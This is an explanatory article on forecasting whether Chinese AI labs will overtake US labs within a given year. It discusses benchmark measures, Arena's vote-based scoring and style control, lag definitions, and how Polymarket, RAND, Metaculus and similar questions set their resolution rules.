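# Forecasting whether Chinese AI labs will overtake US labs within a given year

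## What it would mean for the lead to change hands

Forecasting whether Chinese AI labs will overtake US labs within a given year means estimating the probability that the best AI model from a Chinese company will outperform the best one from an American company before a stated date. These are large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and carry out longer jobs with a computer's tools. Nearly all of the strongest models come from these two countries. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a 2026 post by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01, gives a common reason for caring who is ahead. Models are getting better at programming very quickly, and probably at other skilled work too, so a country whose models stay well in front would hold a large strategic advantage.

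A frontier model is one that was the most capable available, by some stated measure, when its maker released it. The measure is often a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading the results. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests other companies' models, combines nine varied benchmarks into a single score out of 100, the Intelligence Index. One has 132 programming jobs in real software projects, and a model passes if the project's maintainer would accept its change. Another has 70 scientific research tasks, and a third has 1,000 very hard questions, half testing knowledge and half reasoning.

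The main American competitors are Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini), followed by Meta (Muse) and SpaceXAI (Grok). The best-known Chinese labs are Moonshot AI (Kimi), DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen) and Z.ai (GLM). *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes three leading American labs facing a changing group of dozens of Chinese ones. The rankings match that description only loosely. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked the labs in the order Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI, Moonshot, Z.ai, Google, with five American labs on the list and Google behind two Chinese ones. There also seemed to be fewer Chinese labs near the very top than Gul's description suggests. In late October Moonshot's best model scored 46 on the Intelligence Index, while the best downloadable models from DeepSeek and Z.ai scored 32.

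In early December 2026, American models led on the main general measures. On 6 December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Intelligence Index, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each scored 62, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was twelfth with 47 (祁, 2026, *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ["Why are American models ahead again?"]). The gap had been only three points in July, when Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 scored 57 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It was still three points on 23 October, with Kimi K3.1 Pro at 55 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Four days later, Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of the index, with five of its nine tests new or revised, and the gap between those two models grew to 12 points. The rest of the increase came mostly from new American models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra already held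 the first two places by 17 November (Artificial Analysis, 2026, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*).

### Lead, parity and reversal

A country holds the lead on a measure when its best model scores higher than the other country's best model. If the two score the same, the countries are at parity. A reversal happens when the lead passes from one country to the other. If a Chinese model matched Claude Fable 5.2's score of 65, the American lead would end, but this would not be a reversal because China would not be ahead. OpenAI overtaking Anthropic would not be a reversal either, since both are American.

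The definition has to specify a measure, because Chinese models have already led on some narrow ones. When the top American model led the Intelligence Index by 12 points, Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model on one of the index's nine tests, Terminal-Bench 4.0. In July, as scaling01 noted, Kimi K3 beat every other model in a contest at building web pages. Most people who ask who is ahead mean ability across many kinds of work, which has no single agreed measure.

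The score gap is the difference in points between the two countries' best models. On the Intelligence Index, it was 18 in early December. Artificial Analysis also publishes the Progress Index, a separate scale for comparing models over time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 was at 368 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 337 on that index on 3 December, a gap of 31. The two gaps can't be compared directly because the scales have different units, much as a temperature difference has a different number in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. A reader can't tell from either gap alone whether the follower is a few weeks or a few years behind.

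### Two ways to count a lag

The lag is the same difference expressed in months, and it comes in two versions. The backward-looking lag is the time since the leader first reached the follower's present ability. The forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present ability.

Suppose the best American model scores 50 in January and, after steady progress, 80 in July, when the best Chinese model scores 50. The backward-looking lag is six months, because the best American model scored 50 six months earlier. The forward-looking lag depends on how fast Chinese models improve. At 2.5 points a month, half the American pace, they would take twelve months to gain the 30 points needed to reach 80, so the forward-looking lag would be a year. At 10 points a month it would be three months, and the backward-looking lag would still be six. The two lags are equal only if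 Chinese models take as long to go from 50 to 80 as American models did.

Neither figure is the time until the lead changes hands. For that to happen, the follower has to improve faster than the leader for long enough to overtake it. In the slow case, the Chinese labs reach 80 the following July, when the American labs will be at 140 if they keep up their pace (the scale in this example has no ceiling). In the fast case, the Chinese labs reach 80 in October, when the American labs are at 95, and draw level only in January, after six months, with both at 110.

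The backward-looking lag rests on scores that already exist, which is why people usually mean that one when they talk about how far behind China is. The forward-looking lag is itself a forecast, since it depends on guesses about computing power, talent and much else. The difference in size can be considerable. In July 2026 scaling01 put the backward-looking lag of Kimi K3 at about five months. For the time Chinese labs would need to match Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had launched in April, the estimates ran from about nine months to eleven, depending on whether one extended the trend of a single lab or of Chinese models in general. (That count starts at the April launch, so by July a few of those months had already gone by.)

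Even the backward-looking lag needs careful reading, because labs release models weeks or months apart. Raschka was comparing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with proprietary ones. Here the comparison also works for the two countries, since the best open-weight model was also the best Chinese one and the proprietary leader was American. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the score of Claude Fable 5.1, an American model that had come out 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because it grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better, and then it drops. A figure from the week after a Chinese release will therefore make China look closer to America than one from the week before.

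The lag at release also depends on the starting date. Moonshot had offered the model through its paid online service from 23 October, and counting from then would give a lag of 52 days instead of 64. Raschka adds that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and the public record does not show how much earlier.

### Two accounts of the same period

Even with these definitions, sources disagree about how often the lead has changed hands. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that American and Chinese models have swapped first place in the rankings several times since early 2025. But according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, with Chinese models trailing by seven months on average.

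Both accounts cover 2025, but they differ because they measure different things. Stanford HAI drew on Arena, a website where people see two anonymous answers to the same request and vote for the better one. Epoch AI used its own Capabilities Index, a statistical estimate of each model's general ability from its results on many benchmarks. A model can do better on one measure than on the other.

This matters to forecasters. If two people had bet at the start of 2025 on whether a Chinese lab would take the lead that year, without writing down how they would decide the bet, each could have claimed in December to have won, one citing Stanford HAI's account and the other Epoch AI's.

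### What a forecast needs

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 100 per cent that states how likely the forecaster thinks an event is. Someone who gives a Chinese lead a 10 per cent chance is not ruling it out, and its happening would not by itself show that the forecaster was wrong. Forecasters can be checked on their record over many forecasts, and there are formulas for grading it. About one in ten of the events to which a good forecaster gives 10 per cent should occur. Probabilities are also more precise than ordinary commentary such as "China could soon catch up", which is compatible with almost any outcome. People can disagree, and bet, on whether the chance is 10 or 40 per cent.

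A probability that a Chinese lab will overtake the American ones means little without a date. With no deadline, the forecast can never be shown to be false, because the change could always come later. A lead that is quite safe for the next three months may be very unsafe over ten years, so a probability for 2027 does not carry over to 2030. Even within one year, China is more likely to lead at some point than to lead on the last day.

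A forecast also needs a way to settle it. This can be a person's judgment, or a published table that everyone has agreed beforehand to accept, with a rule for reading it. In October, Artificial Analysis changed its tests for good reasons, and the gap jumped from 3 points to 12 in a day even though neither model had changed. That changed the answer for anyone who had forecast the size of the gap.

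Forecasters commonly start from a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. If it has rained in a town on six of the last thirty May Days, 20 per cent is a sensible first guess for the next one. The forecaster then adjusts the number for the specifics of the case. For the AI question, an 18-point gap in December is a reason to lower the estimate, and a strong new Chinese model due in the spring would be a reason to raise it.

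The difficulty is in choosing which past cases to count. Epoch AI's measure shows no reversals since 2023, so a forecaster who uses it will start with a low probability, though not zero, because a few years without an event cannot show that it is impossible. A forecaster who takes Stanford HAI's description at face value will count several changes in little more than a year and start with a high probability. The two could agree on every fact about Chinese and American AI. Because three years is a short history, some forecasters look further back, to earlier technology races between countries, and accept that those cases resemble this one less closely.

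Several kinds of evidence bear on the question. User votes show which answers people prefer, average test scores show how models perform on a chosen set of tasks, and statistical estimates such as Epoch AI's are meant to measure the general ability behind the scores. A forecaster can extend the trend in any of these measures a year ahead by assuming it will continue. Past technology races give some idea of how often a leader loses its place. Other factors could change the trends, including access to advanced chips and distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs or judgements of a stronger one. Forecasters and betting markets have also published their own estimates. This evidence can inform a probability only after someone has defined exactly which event is being forecast.

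## Writing a question that can be judged true or false

Resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding whether a forecast question resolves yes or no. They matter a lot here because the leaders in AI rankings have similar scores and change often. Several forecasting sites have run questions on whether China will take the lead, and their rules differ on ties, dates and which companies count as Chinese.

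### Three Polymarket questions for 2026

Polymarket is a betting site where people trade shares that pay one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Its questions about the best AI model usually rely on Arena's overall text ranking, but the timing and the treatment of ties vary. In *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31?*, the answer is yes if a Chinese company's model has the highest score, without a tie, at any time from the market's opening through the last minute of 31 December 2026. *Which companies will have a #1 AI model by December 31?* has the same deadline, but it uses the Rank column, and a tie for first is enough. In *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*, only the ranking at noon New York time on 31 December counts. If companies tie on rank, Polymarket will compare their scores (including decimals that the site doesn't display), then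 the alphabetical order of their names.

The table below shows how the three questions would resolve in four hypothetical cases, assuming no Chinese model comes close to first place at any other time.

| What happens in the ranking | Chinese-company question | "#1 model" question | End-of-2026 question |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese model leads by two points for one day in autumn | Yes | Yes | No |
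| A Chinese and an American model share first place for a week in autumn, with equal scores | No | Yes | No |
| Alibaba and Anthropic are exactly level at noon on 31 December | No | Yes | Yes, because Alibaba comes first in the alphabet |
| A Chinese model takes first place at 8 pm on 31 December | Yes | Yes | No |

If a Chinese company on Polymarket's list satisfies either of the other two questions, it also satisfies the "#1 model" question, so that question is at least as likely to resolve yes. But Polymarket lists the companies separately, so there is no single figure for the chance that at least one Chinese company reaches first place. Adding up the companies' chances would overstate it, because more than one of them could reach first place during the year.

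All three questions use the ranking with style control switched off. Style control is a statistical adjustment for the length and formatting of answers, and it can change a model's place. Polymarket has not always made the same choice. A question for the end of 2025, copied in Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?*, used the ranking with style control on, which was then the ranking site's default. The rules of a question for the first half of 2026, as copied in Accrue's *Will a Chinese AI model become #1 by June 30?*, don't specify a setting. If a Chinese model had led only one version of the ranking, both sides could have argued that they had won. A tie for first was enough in that question but not in the Chinese-company question, which has almost the same title.

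Whether a question uses score or rank can also matter. Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first…* (2025) uses "Rank (UB)", short for upper bound. This rank was one plus the number of models that were better by more than the margin of error, so several models could share first place. But the weekly tables in *AI大模型周榜* (2026) ("Weekly ranking of large AI models"), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, number the models more or less in order of score, even where the gaps are smaller than the error. If Arena's own Rank column now works this way, shared first places will be rare, and the "#1 model" question will be only slightly easier to satisfy than the Chinese-company one, whereas it would have been much easier under the older system.

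The same change affects Solflare's *Will a Chinese AI model be #1 this year?*, a market on the exchange Kalshi. A Chinese model has to be alone in first place by rank. With the older ranks, that would have required a lead larger than the margin of error, but with ranks that follow the score, a one-point lead would be enough. Under Kalshi's rules, the answer is also yes if two Chinese models share first place. Polymarket seems to have missed this case. Read literally, its Chinese-company rules give a no, because neither model scores strictly higher than all others.

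By late November 2026, a yes looked unlikely under any of these rules. IT之家 reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led in the week of 16 to 22 November with 1,527 points, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3, was 22nd with 1,488. Gemini 4 Carbon had also been first the week before, so Google is probably the answer to Good Judgment Open's question, whose fixed date was 13 November.

### How earlier questions ended

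The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a forecasting site run by the American research institute RAND, set a lower bar in October 2024. *In the next 12 months, will a Large Language Model built by…* (2024) required a Chinese organisation's model to reach the top three of Arena's overall ranking within a year. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third three and a half months later, on 23 January 2025, and the question resolved as yes. The rules specified the category and the column to read, which many questions don't, but they didn't specify a style-control setting or a minimum time in the top three. The result is also weak evidence about who was ahead, since a model can rank third behind two American models.

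On Metaculus, a forecasting site where people predict without betting money, the users dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* The question opened in May 2023 and resolved as yes on 28 May 2024. The test was probably the size of a lab's training runs. A companion question that opened and resolved on the same two days, Metaculus' *When will a Chinese AI Lab train a model…* (2023), was about the first Chinese model trained with at least 2.1 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, roughly a tenth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4. A lab can pass that threshold and still be well behind, so someone who saw only the title and the result might wrongly conclude that a Chinese lab had reached the frontier.

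Other definitions are looser still. The *Long list of AI questions*, a collection of draft questions for forecasters, defines a "leading lab" as one that has, in the last two years, carried out a training run using at least a hundredth as much computing power as the largest ever. This definition is useful for counting serious competitors but unsuitable for deciding which country is ahead.

The *State of AI Report*, an annual survey by the investor Nathan Benaich, contains predictions that its team grades a year later. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) quotes one from 2025: "A Chinese lab overtakes the US lab dominated frontier on a major leaderboard", with LMArena (Arena's former name) and Artificial Analysis as examples. The team graded it a hit because Kimi K3 took first place in July 2026 on WebDev, Arena's web-page contest. Kimi K3 had only just entered the top ten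 in the overall ranking that week, IT之家 reported.

That grade is hard to reconcile with the team's earlier explanation. In State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, the team wrote that "a narrow subtask win does not clear the bar" and that the result should cover broad ability and survive routine updates of the leaderboard. The WebDev result fails the first of these conditions. When it graded the prediction, the team acknowledged that the lead was on one task and was neither overall nor sustained. In the launch text of *State of AI Report 2026*, Benaich (2026) described the correct prediction as a Chinese lab topping a "major task leaderboard", but the word "task" was not in the original. WebDev is arguably a major leaderboard, so the original wording allows the prediction to be graded true, but it allows a grade of false just as easily.

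Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025) also gives a shorter version of the prediction, "A Chinese lab tops a global leaderboard", which doesn't mention the frontier or the United States. Under that wording, even a popularity ranking might count. In August 2026, Global Times' *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026) reported that Chinese models held the top four places on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. OpenRouter ranks models by how much text they process, and developers often choose a model because it is cheap.

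### Dates, duration and margin

An any-time question, which counts a lead at any moment in the period, suits someone who wants to know whether a Chinese lab can get ahead at all. A fixed-date question counts only a lead on one chosen day, which is easier to check but can misrepresent the rest of the year. If a Chinese model led from February to November and then lost first place to an American release in December, a year-end question would resolve to no.

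Any-time questions have the opposite weakness, because a single day in the lead is enough to make the answer true. The State of AI team wanted a lead that would outlast routine updates but gave no number of days. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index can help in choosing one. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after March 2023, and the next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. A rule that one model must lead for four months would have excluded every leader except GPT-4. It makes more sense to apply the minimum to the country, so that one Chinese model can take over from another without restarting the count. A minimum of about a month would exclude the briefest leads and still allow for a normal gap between releases.

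A model's lead can also be smaller than the margin of error. In early September, IT之家 listed Claude Fable 5 at 1,507 points, plus or minus 5, and Claude Opus 4.6 at 1,505, plus or minus 4. If the two errors are independent, the margin on the difference between the scores is √(5² + 4²), or about 6.4 points. The two-point lead is well within that margin, so nobody could say with confidence which model voters preferred.

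This matters more in an any-time question. Suppose a Chinese and an American model are equally good, and new votes keep moving their scores slightly. The Chinese model will be ahead at roughly half of the checks, and over a few months it is very likely to be ahead at least once. Under Polymarket's Chinese-company rules, parity would usually be enough for a yes, even though a tie officially fails. Requiring a lead larger than the margin of error would prevent this, but it would delay or rule out a yes when a Chinese model is in fact slightly better.

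Stanford HAI reported that DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the best American model in February 2025. A tie like that would resolve the "#1 model" question as true and the Chinese-company question as false.

### Which companies count as Chinese

The question needs to define which companies count as Chinese, because some are harder to classify than Moonshot or Anthropic. One example is a company that moves its head office to Singapore while most of its researchers stay in Beijing. The RAND Forecasting Initiative counts an organisation as Chinese if it meets any one of three tests: headquarters in mainland China, most of its research and development on language models there, or at least half of its ownership or control there. The company in Singapore would count as Chinese under the second test. It would not count under Polymarket's rules, which name eleven Chinese companies as examples but exclude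 any company with its headquarters outside China. A question on whether Chinese labs will overtake US labs is therefore slightly more likely to resolve yes under RAND's definition, and the difference would grow if Chinese labs began to move abroad.

In the reverse case, where a foreign company has a Chinese subsidiary, RAND counts a model as Chinese only if the subsidiary did most of the development. Good Judgment Open has a single answer option for "a Chinese organization" and lists Alibaba, Baidu and Z.ai as examples, but does not define the term. The examples are probably enough for a year in which only well-known labs compete, but they would not help settle a disputed case.

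A question about whether Chinese labs will overtake US labs should compare only those two countries. If a French model ranked first, a Chinese model second and an American model third, China would have overtaken the United States, but the answer under Polymarket's rules would still be no because the Chinese model would not be first in the world.

Fine-tunes, which are existing models that someone has trained further, are harder to classify. Anyone can make one from an open-weight model. *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* (2025) quotes Benaich as writing that Alibaba's Qwen was the basis for 40 per cent of all new fine-tunes on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Suppose an American company fine-tuned Kimi K3.1 Pro and took first place. Polymarket goes by ownership, so it would count the model as American, although Moonshot had done most of the expensive work. There are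 reasonable arguments for counting it either way, so the rules should settle this in advance.

### Public and internal models

Labs use new models internally before releasing them. For example, scaling01 notes that, according to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a developer's report on testing a model), Anthropic's employees had access to the model from 24 February 2026. Anthropic launched it six weeks later, on 7 April, and only for selected partners. The February version may not have been the same as the one in the system card.

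If a Chinese lab had released a model in mid-March that was better than every public American model but worse than Mythos Preview, China would have taken the lead among public models. If the question also counted internal models, forecasters would have seen a yes in March and learned in April that it was wrong, because nobody outside Anthropic could have known at the time that China was still behind. A restricted release is also hard to classify as public or internal, because some outsiders can use the model but most people can't.

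On Manifold, where people bet with play money, *Will a Chinese-made AI beat o3's December score on Frontier Math…* asked whether a Chinese model would beat the 25.2 per cent that OpenAI's o3 had scored on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems. As a compromise, the model did not have to be public, but its score did, and Epoch AI had to verify it. Another copy of the question adds that the answer would be no if the score was not widely known by the end of 2025, even if it came to light later. One trader objected that Epoch AI might not give Chinese companies any access to its problems. If so, a no could have meant only that nobody had run the test.

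Public models can also become unavailable. According to Benaich, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone until 1 July. If a question counts only models available on the day it is judged, such an order could give a Chinese lab the lead even if its own models hadn't improved. Leaderboards drop models too. IT之家 noted in November that Claude Opus 4.8 had left Arena's list that week.

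### One measure or several, and what happens when they change

Benaich also points out that Anthropic led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in 2026 while Google led Arena. Which Chinese model is best can also depend on the measure. In November, Kimi K3 was China's best model on Arena, six points ahead of the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was China's best on the Intelligence Index. A question with one measure is easy to settle, but the answer may depend on that measure's peculiarities. If a lead on any one of several measures is enough, each added measure makes a yes more likely, whereas requiring China to lead on all of them means one slow or unusual measure can block a yes for the whole year.

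Publishers also change their measures. The Intelligence Index got a new version in October, and Arena has changed too. The rules for Polymarket's *Best AI model on August 31?* give a new web address for the ranking and a new name for the setting without style control ("Adjustments: None"), and they exclude models labeled "AutoEval". None of this was in the rules for Polymarket's end-of-2026 question, which still give the old address. Polymarket's meaning is probably clear enough. If it weren't, holders of a crypto token called UMA would decide, according to Orrery's *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31?*, a page that tracks the market.

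Question writers have handled the complete loss of a source in at least four ways. In the Chinese-company question, Polymarket would use another, unspecified source. Polymarket's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* would resolve to no. The August question would resolve to "Other". Manifold's FrontierMath question would settle at the current market price if the benchmark changed too much for a fair comparison. A default of no is simple, but forecasters then have to lower the chance of a yes to allow for a website closing, which is unrelated to AI.

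### A model question for 2027

The question is whether the best Chinese AI model will overtake the best American one in 2027. Each rule is in italics, followed by the reason for it.

1. *Part A is yes if the best Chinese model is ahead of the best American model at noon UTC on five Mondays in a row, the first of them in 2027. Part B is yes if it is ahead at noon UTC on 31 December 2027.* People mean both things when they talk about overtaking within a year, and the chances differ. Five Mondays span four weeks, which removes one-day leads. A lead that begins in December can still satisfy Part A in January 2028. Part B can be yes while Part A is no, if China takes the lead just before the end of the year and soon loses it.

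2. *"Ahead" means having a higher published score on at least two of three measures at the same check. The measures are the Score column of Arena's overall text ranking with style control on, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and the Epoch Capabilities Index.* The three rest on different evidence (votes, averaged test scores and a statistical estimate of ability), so a quirk in one of them can't settle the question. A win on a single task, such as building web pages, doesn't count. Style control stays on so that long or heavily formatted answers don't decide the result.

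3. *Equal scores do not count as a lead, and there is no minimum gap.* Equality is parity. A minimum gap would have to be different on each scale, and where the error is large it could rule out a real but narrow lead. Agreement between two measures over five Mondays gives some protection against chance instead.

4. *A company is Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in mainland China or Hong Kong, or if most of its staff who develop language models work there. Any other company is American if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. Each company keeps the status it had on 1 January 2027, or on the day of its first release if that is later. Models from other countries do not count.* The staff test covers a Chinese lab with an office address in Singapore. Using the parent company avoids arguments about subsidiaries such as Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters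 in London. Fixing the status means that a company can't change the answer by moving in the middle of the year.

5. *A model that a company in one country has built from the other country's open-weight model counts for neither. Training on another model's outputs does not change a model's nationality.* The question is which country's labs can make the best model, and a fine-tune of a foreign model is poor evidence of that. Distillation is different, because outsiders can rarely establish how much of it took place.

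6. *A model counts from the day on which the general public in its home country can use it, through an app, a paid service or a download, without individual approval from the developer.* This excludes internal models, whose scores nobody can check, and restricted releases such as that of Mythos Preview. The words "in its home country" keep in a model that a government has barred from export.

7. *If a developer withdraws a model, or a publisher removes it from a list, its last score stands for as long as the publisher uses the same version of the measure.* Otherwise a legal order or a tidied-up table could hand the lead to the other country.

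8. *Each check uses the current version of each measure and the scores visible at that moment. Nobody may fill in an estimate for a model without a score.* New versions are often better tests, and publishers may stop updating the old ones. Estimates are ruled out because they can differ a good deal. When Kimi K3 came out in July, scaling01 first estimated its score on Epoch AI's index at 158.3, and then at 155.5 once more test results were available. The cost of this rule is that a slow publisher can delay a yes.

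9. *If a publisher shows no ranking at a check, its most recent one counts for up to 60 days. After that, China has to lead on both of the other measures. If two measures are gone for more than 60 days, the question is void, unless it has already ended.* A short outage shouldn't interrupt a run of five Mondays. Voiding the question is fairer than a default of no, because forecasters are then judged on AI and not on whether websites survive.

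10. *Three people, named before the question opens and with no bet on it, save a copy of each ranking at every check and settle anything these rules leave unclear by majority vote.* The *Long list of AI questions* has a similar device, which it calls a resolution council. Some cases will always need judgement, such as whether a maker has disguised a fine-tune as its own model, and it is better that the people deciding them did not make the forecast.

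## What people's votes between models show

Most betting questions about a Chinese lead depend on Arena's rankings, as does Stanford HAI's statement that American and Chinese models have swapped first place several times. By 22 November 2026, visitors had cast 9.2 million votes on 427 models for the text ranking, which Arena (2026) presents as a measure of which model is best at everyday chat.

### From a vote to a score

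A visitor types a request, and two models picked by the site answer it, labelled Model A and Model B. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one of the answers, calling it a tie or rejecting both. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes, the site reveals the models' names only afterwards, so a company's reputation can't influence the vote.

A plain winning percentage would flatter a model that mostly met weak opponents. The site's founders, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, instead fitted a Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 that gives each competitor one number for strength. On Arena's scale, if model A scores d points more than model B, A's expected share of the votes between them is

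1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

When two models have equal Arena scores, each has an expected share of 50 per cent of the votes between them. A 100-point lead raises the leader's expected share to 64 per cent, and a 400-point lead puts the odds at ten to one in its favour. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), which reanalyses Arena's votes, counts a tie as half a win for each model, so its expected share includes half of the ties.

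A computer finds the scores that would have made the actual votes most likely. Suppose voters prefer model A to model B 64 per cent of the time, and B to C equally often. Scores that put A 100 points above B, and B 100 points above C, fit both results. They also imply that voters would prefer A to C 76 per cent of the time, even if the two have never been compared. If voters do compare them and prefer A only 70 per cent of the time, no set of scores fits all three results exactly, so the computer uses the scores that fit best overall.

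All the votes go into one calculation, so a model's score can change when the model hasn't. Scores can also change when the method does. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site began counting votes in May 2026 from ordinary chats that it had turned into contests. It also corrected those votes for bias towards the answer on the left and towards models from the company whose model the visitor was already using.

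In March 2026, Stanford HAI put the best American model, Claude Opus 4.6, at 1,503 points and the best Chinese one, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, at 1,464. With d = 39, the formula implies that voters should prefer Claude's answer about 55.6% of the time. In February 2025 the gap was 5 points, which gives about 50.7%.

### Why 2.7 per cent is not the size of the lead

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so, as Chiang and colleagues note, adding the same number to every score does not change the result. Stanford HAI described the 39-point lead as 2.7 per cent, which is 39 divided by 1,464, but that percentage depends on the scale's arbitrary zero point. Adding 1,000 to every score would make the same lead 1.6 per cent, and subtracting 1,000 would make it 8.4 per cent, though voters would still prefer Claude 56 times in 100.

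These percentages also make large differences look small. On 22 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was 222 points above Granite 4.1 8B, a small IBM model. That is a lead of "17 per cent", but it corresponds to winning 78 per cent of the votes between the two.

The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported that the gap had fallen to 2.7 per cent from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The older figures are differences in test results and the newer one is a ratio of Arena scores, so they don't form a trend. The gap on Arena has narrowed, though. Voronoi's *Comparing U.S. vs. Chinese AI Model Performance*, a chart based on the 2025 AI Index, shows an American lead of 103 points in January 2024, equivalent to winning about 64 per cent of votes.

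### Style control and shared ranks

People tend to vote for long, neatly formatted answers. In August 2024, LMSYS, the research group that then ran Arena, introduced an adjustment for this, which it explained in *Does style matter?* (2024). For each vote, the calculation also includes the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages. Each difference gets its own coefficient, so a model earns less credit for wins that its style can explain.

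Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, against 0.031 for lists. If the coefficients are per standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good one would get about 56 per cent of the votes. That edge is as large as the American advantage in March 2026. With the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell from sixth place to eleventh and Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth.

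LMSYS warned that the adjustment is imperfect. A model may write a longer answer because it explains its reasoning, and style control then removes credit for some real quality as well as for padding. Either version of the ranking is defensible, and the choice between them has moved Chinese models both up and down. DeepSeek-R1 ranked higher with style control in January 2025. In June, a DeepSeek model was joint third without it and sixth with it, according to a copy of the ranking in Cherry AI's *Model Leaderboard* (2025).

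The DeepSeek model tied for third place because Arena's older ranking rule counted another model as ahead only if its whole confidence interval, the range of plausible scores, was higher. The DeepSeek model scored 1,424, with a range of 1,418 to 1,429. Two Google models were ahead because their ranges started at 1,472 and 1,440. Two OpenAI models scored 1,428, but their ranges overlapped with DeepSeek's, so all three ranked third.

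Arena ranks one model above another only when their ranges don't overlap, which is a cautious rule. If two scores each have a margin of error of 5 points, a difference of about 7 is statistically significant, but the ranges overlap until the difference reaches 10. In July 2025, Arena began giving less weight to pairs of models that met often. This widened the ranges, and shared places became more common. That October, four American models shared first place in an LMArena overview.

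### DeepSeek-R1 and the AI Index

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. *How DeepSeek‑R1 Is Challenging OpenAI’s o1 and Shaping the AI Landscape*, a blog post from AI Code to Success, reports that within days R1 ranked third on Arena with 1,357 points, and tied for first with OpenAI's o1 under style control. The post gets the year wrong, but the third-place ranking matches the result that settled RAND's forecasting question.

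Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes what followed inconsistently. It says in one passage that R1 "trailed" o1, in another that R1 "briefly matched" the top American model, and in a third that DeepSeek had "matched and surpassed" the top American systems. It also says the two countries' models have traded places "multiple times since early 2025". Its figures for February 2025, taken from Arena's historical ranking with style control on, are 1,400 for R1 and 1,405 for o1.

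"Matched" is defensible because a 5-point gap could easily have been chance. In a copy of Arena's April 2025 ranking on Hugging Face, a model with about 11,600 votes had a margin of error of 5 or 6 points either way. "Surpassed" contradicts Stanford HAI's own figures, and Stanford HAI doesn't give dates for the changes in first place. It also says the gap over the following year varied between near parity and a low single-digit percentage, which sounds like an American lead of changing size. "Performance rankings" might include rankings other than the overall one, but Stanford HAI doesn't name any next to the claim.

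*Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), Stanford HAI's own summary, repeated the claim that the US and China have traded the lead, and The Next Web wrote that they had done so multiple times since February 2025. But Arena's dated evidence contains one tie and no clear reversal, so the claim is a poor source for a base rate.

Even the size of the gap in February 2025 differs between editions of the report. Voronoi, citing the 2025 edition, gives 23 points, while the 2026 edition gives 5. Style control probably explains the difference. In the April copy on Hugging Face, two American models from around the start of February scored 1,380 and 1,375 without style control, and R1 scored 1,361. The 19-point gap between R1 and the higher-scoring American model is close to the 23 points from the 2025 edition.

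### First place on the overall ranking

The table gives the position of Chinese models in the overall text ranking on the dates for which there is a record.

| Date | Style control | Position of Chinese models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Off | DeepSeek-R1 third | AI Code to Success |
| January 2025 | On | DeepSeek-R1 joint first with o1 | AI Code to Success |
| February 2025 | On | DeepSeek-R1 5 points behind o1 | Stanford HAI |
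| April 2025 | Off and on | Behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Hugging Face |
| June 2025 | Off | DeepSeek joint third | Cherry AI |
| June 2025 | On | DeepSeek sixth | Cherry AI |
| October 2025 | Site's default | None among the four models in first place | LMArena |
| March 2026 | On | Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview 39 points behind | Stanford HAI |
| November 2026 | Site's default | None in the top 15 | Arena |

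On this evidence, a Chinese model has probably never been alone in first place, with or without style control. The evidence is weaker for the rankings without style control, because the last direct observation of them is from June 2025. However, Polymarket's any-time question for 2026 uses those rankings, and no Chinese lead had settled it by late November. *Open Models Tack Toward the Frontier*, by the investor Tunguz (2026), includes a chart covering 2023 to July 2026 with the caption that open-weight models "have not materially led". This category includes DeepSeek's models but not proprietary Chinese ones such as Dola-Seed.

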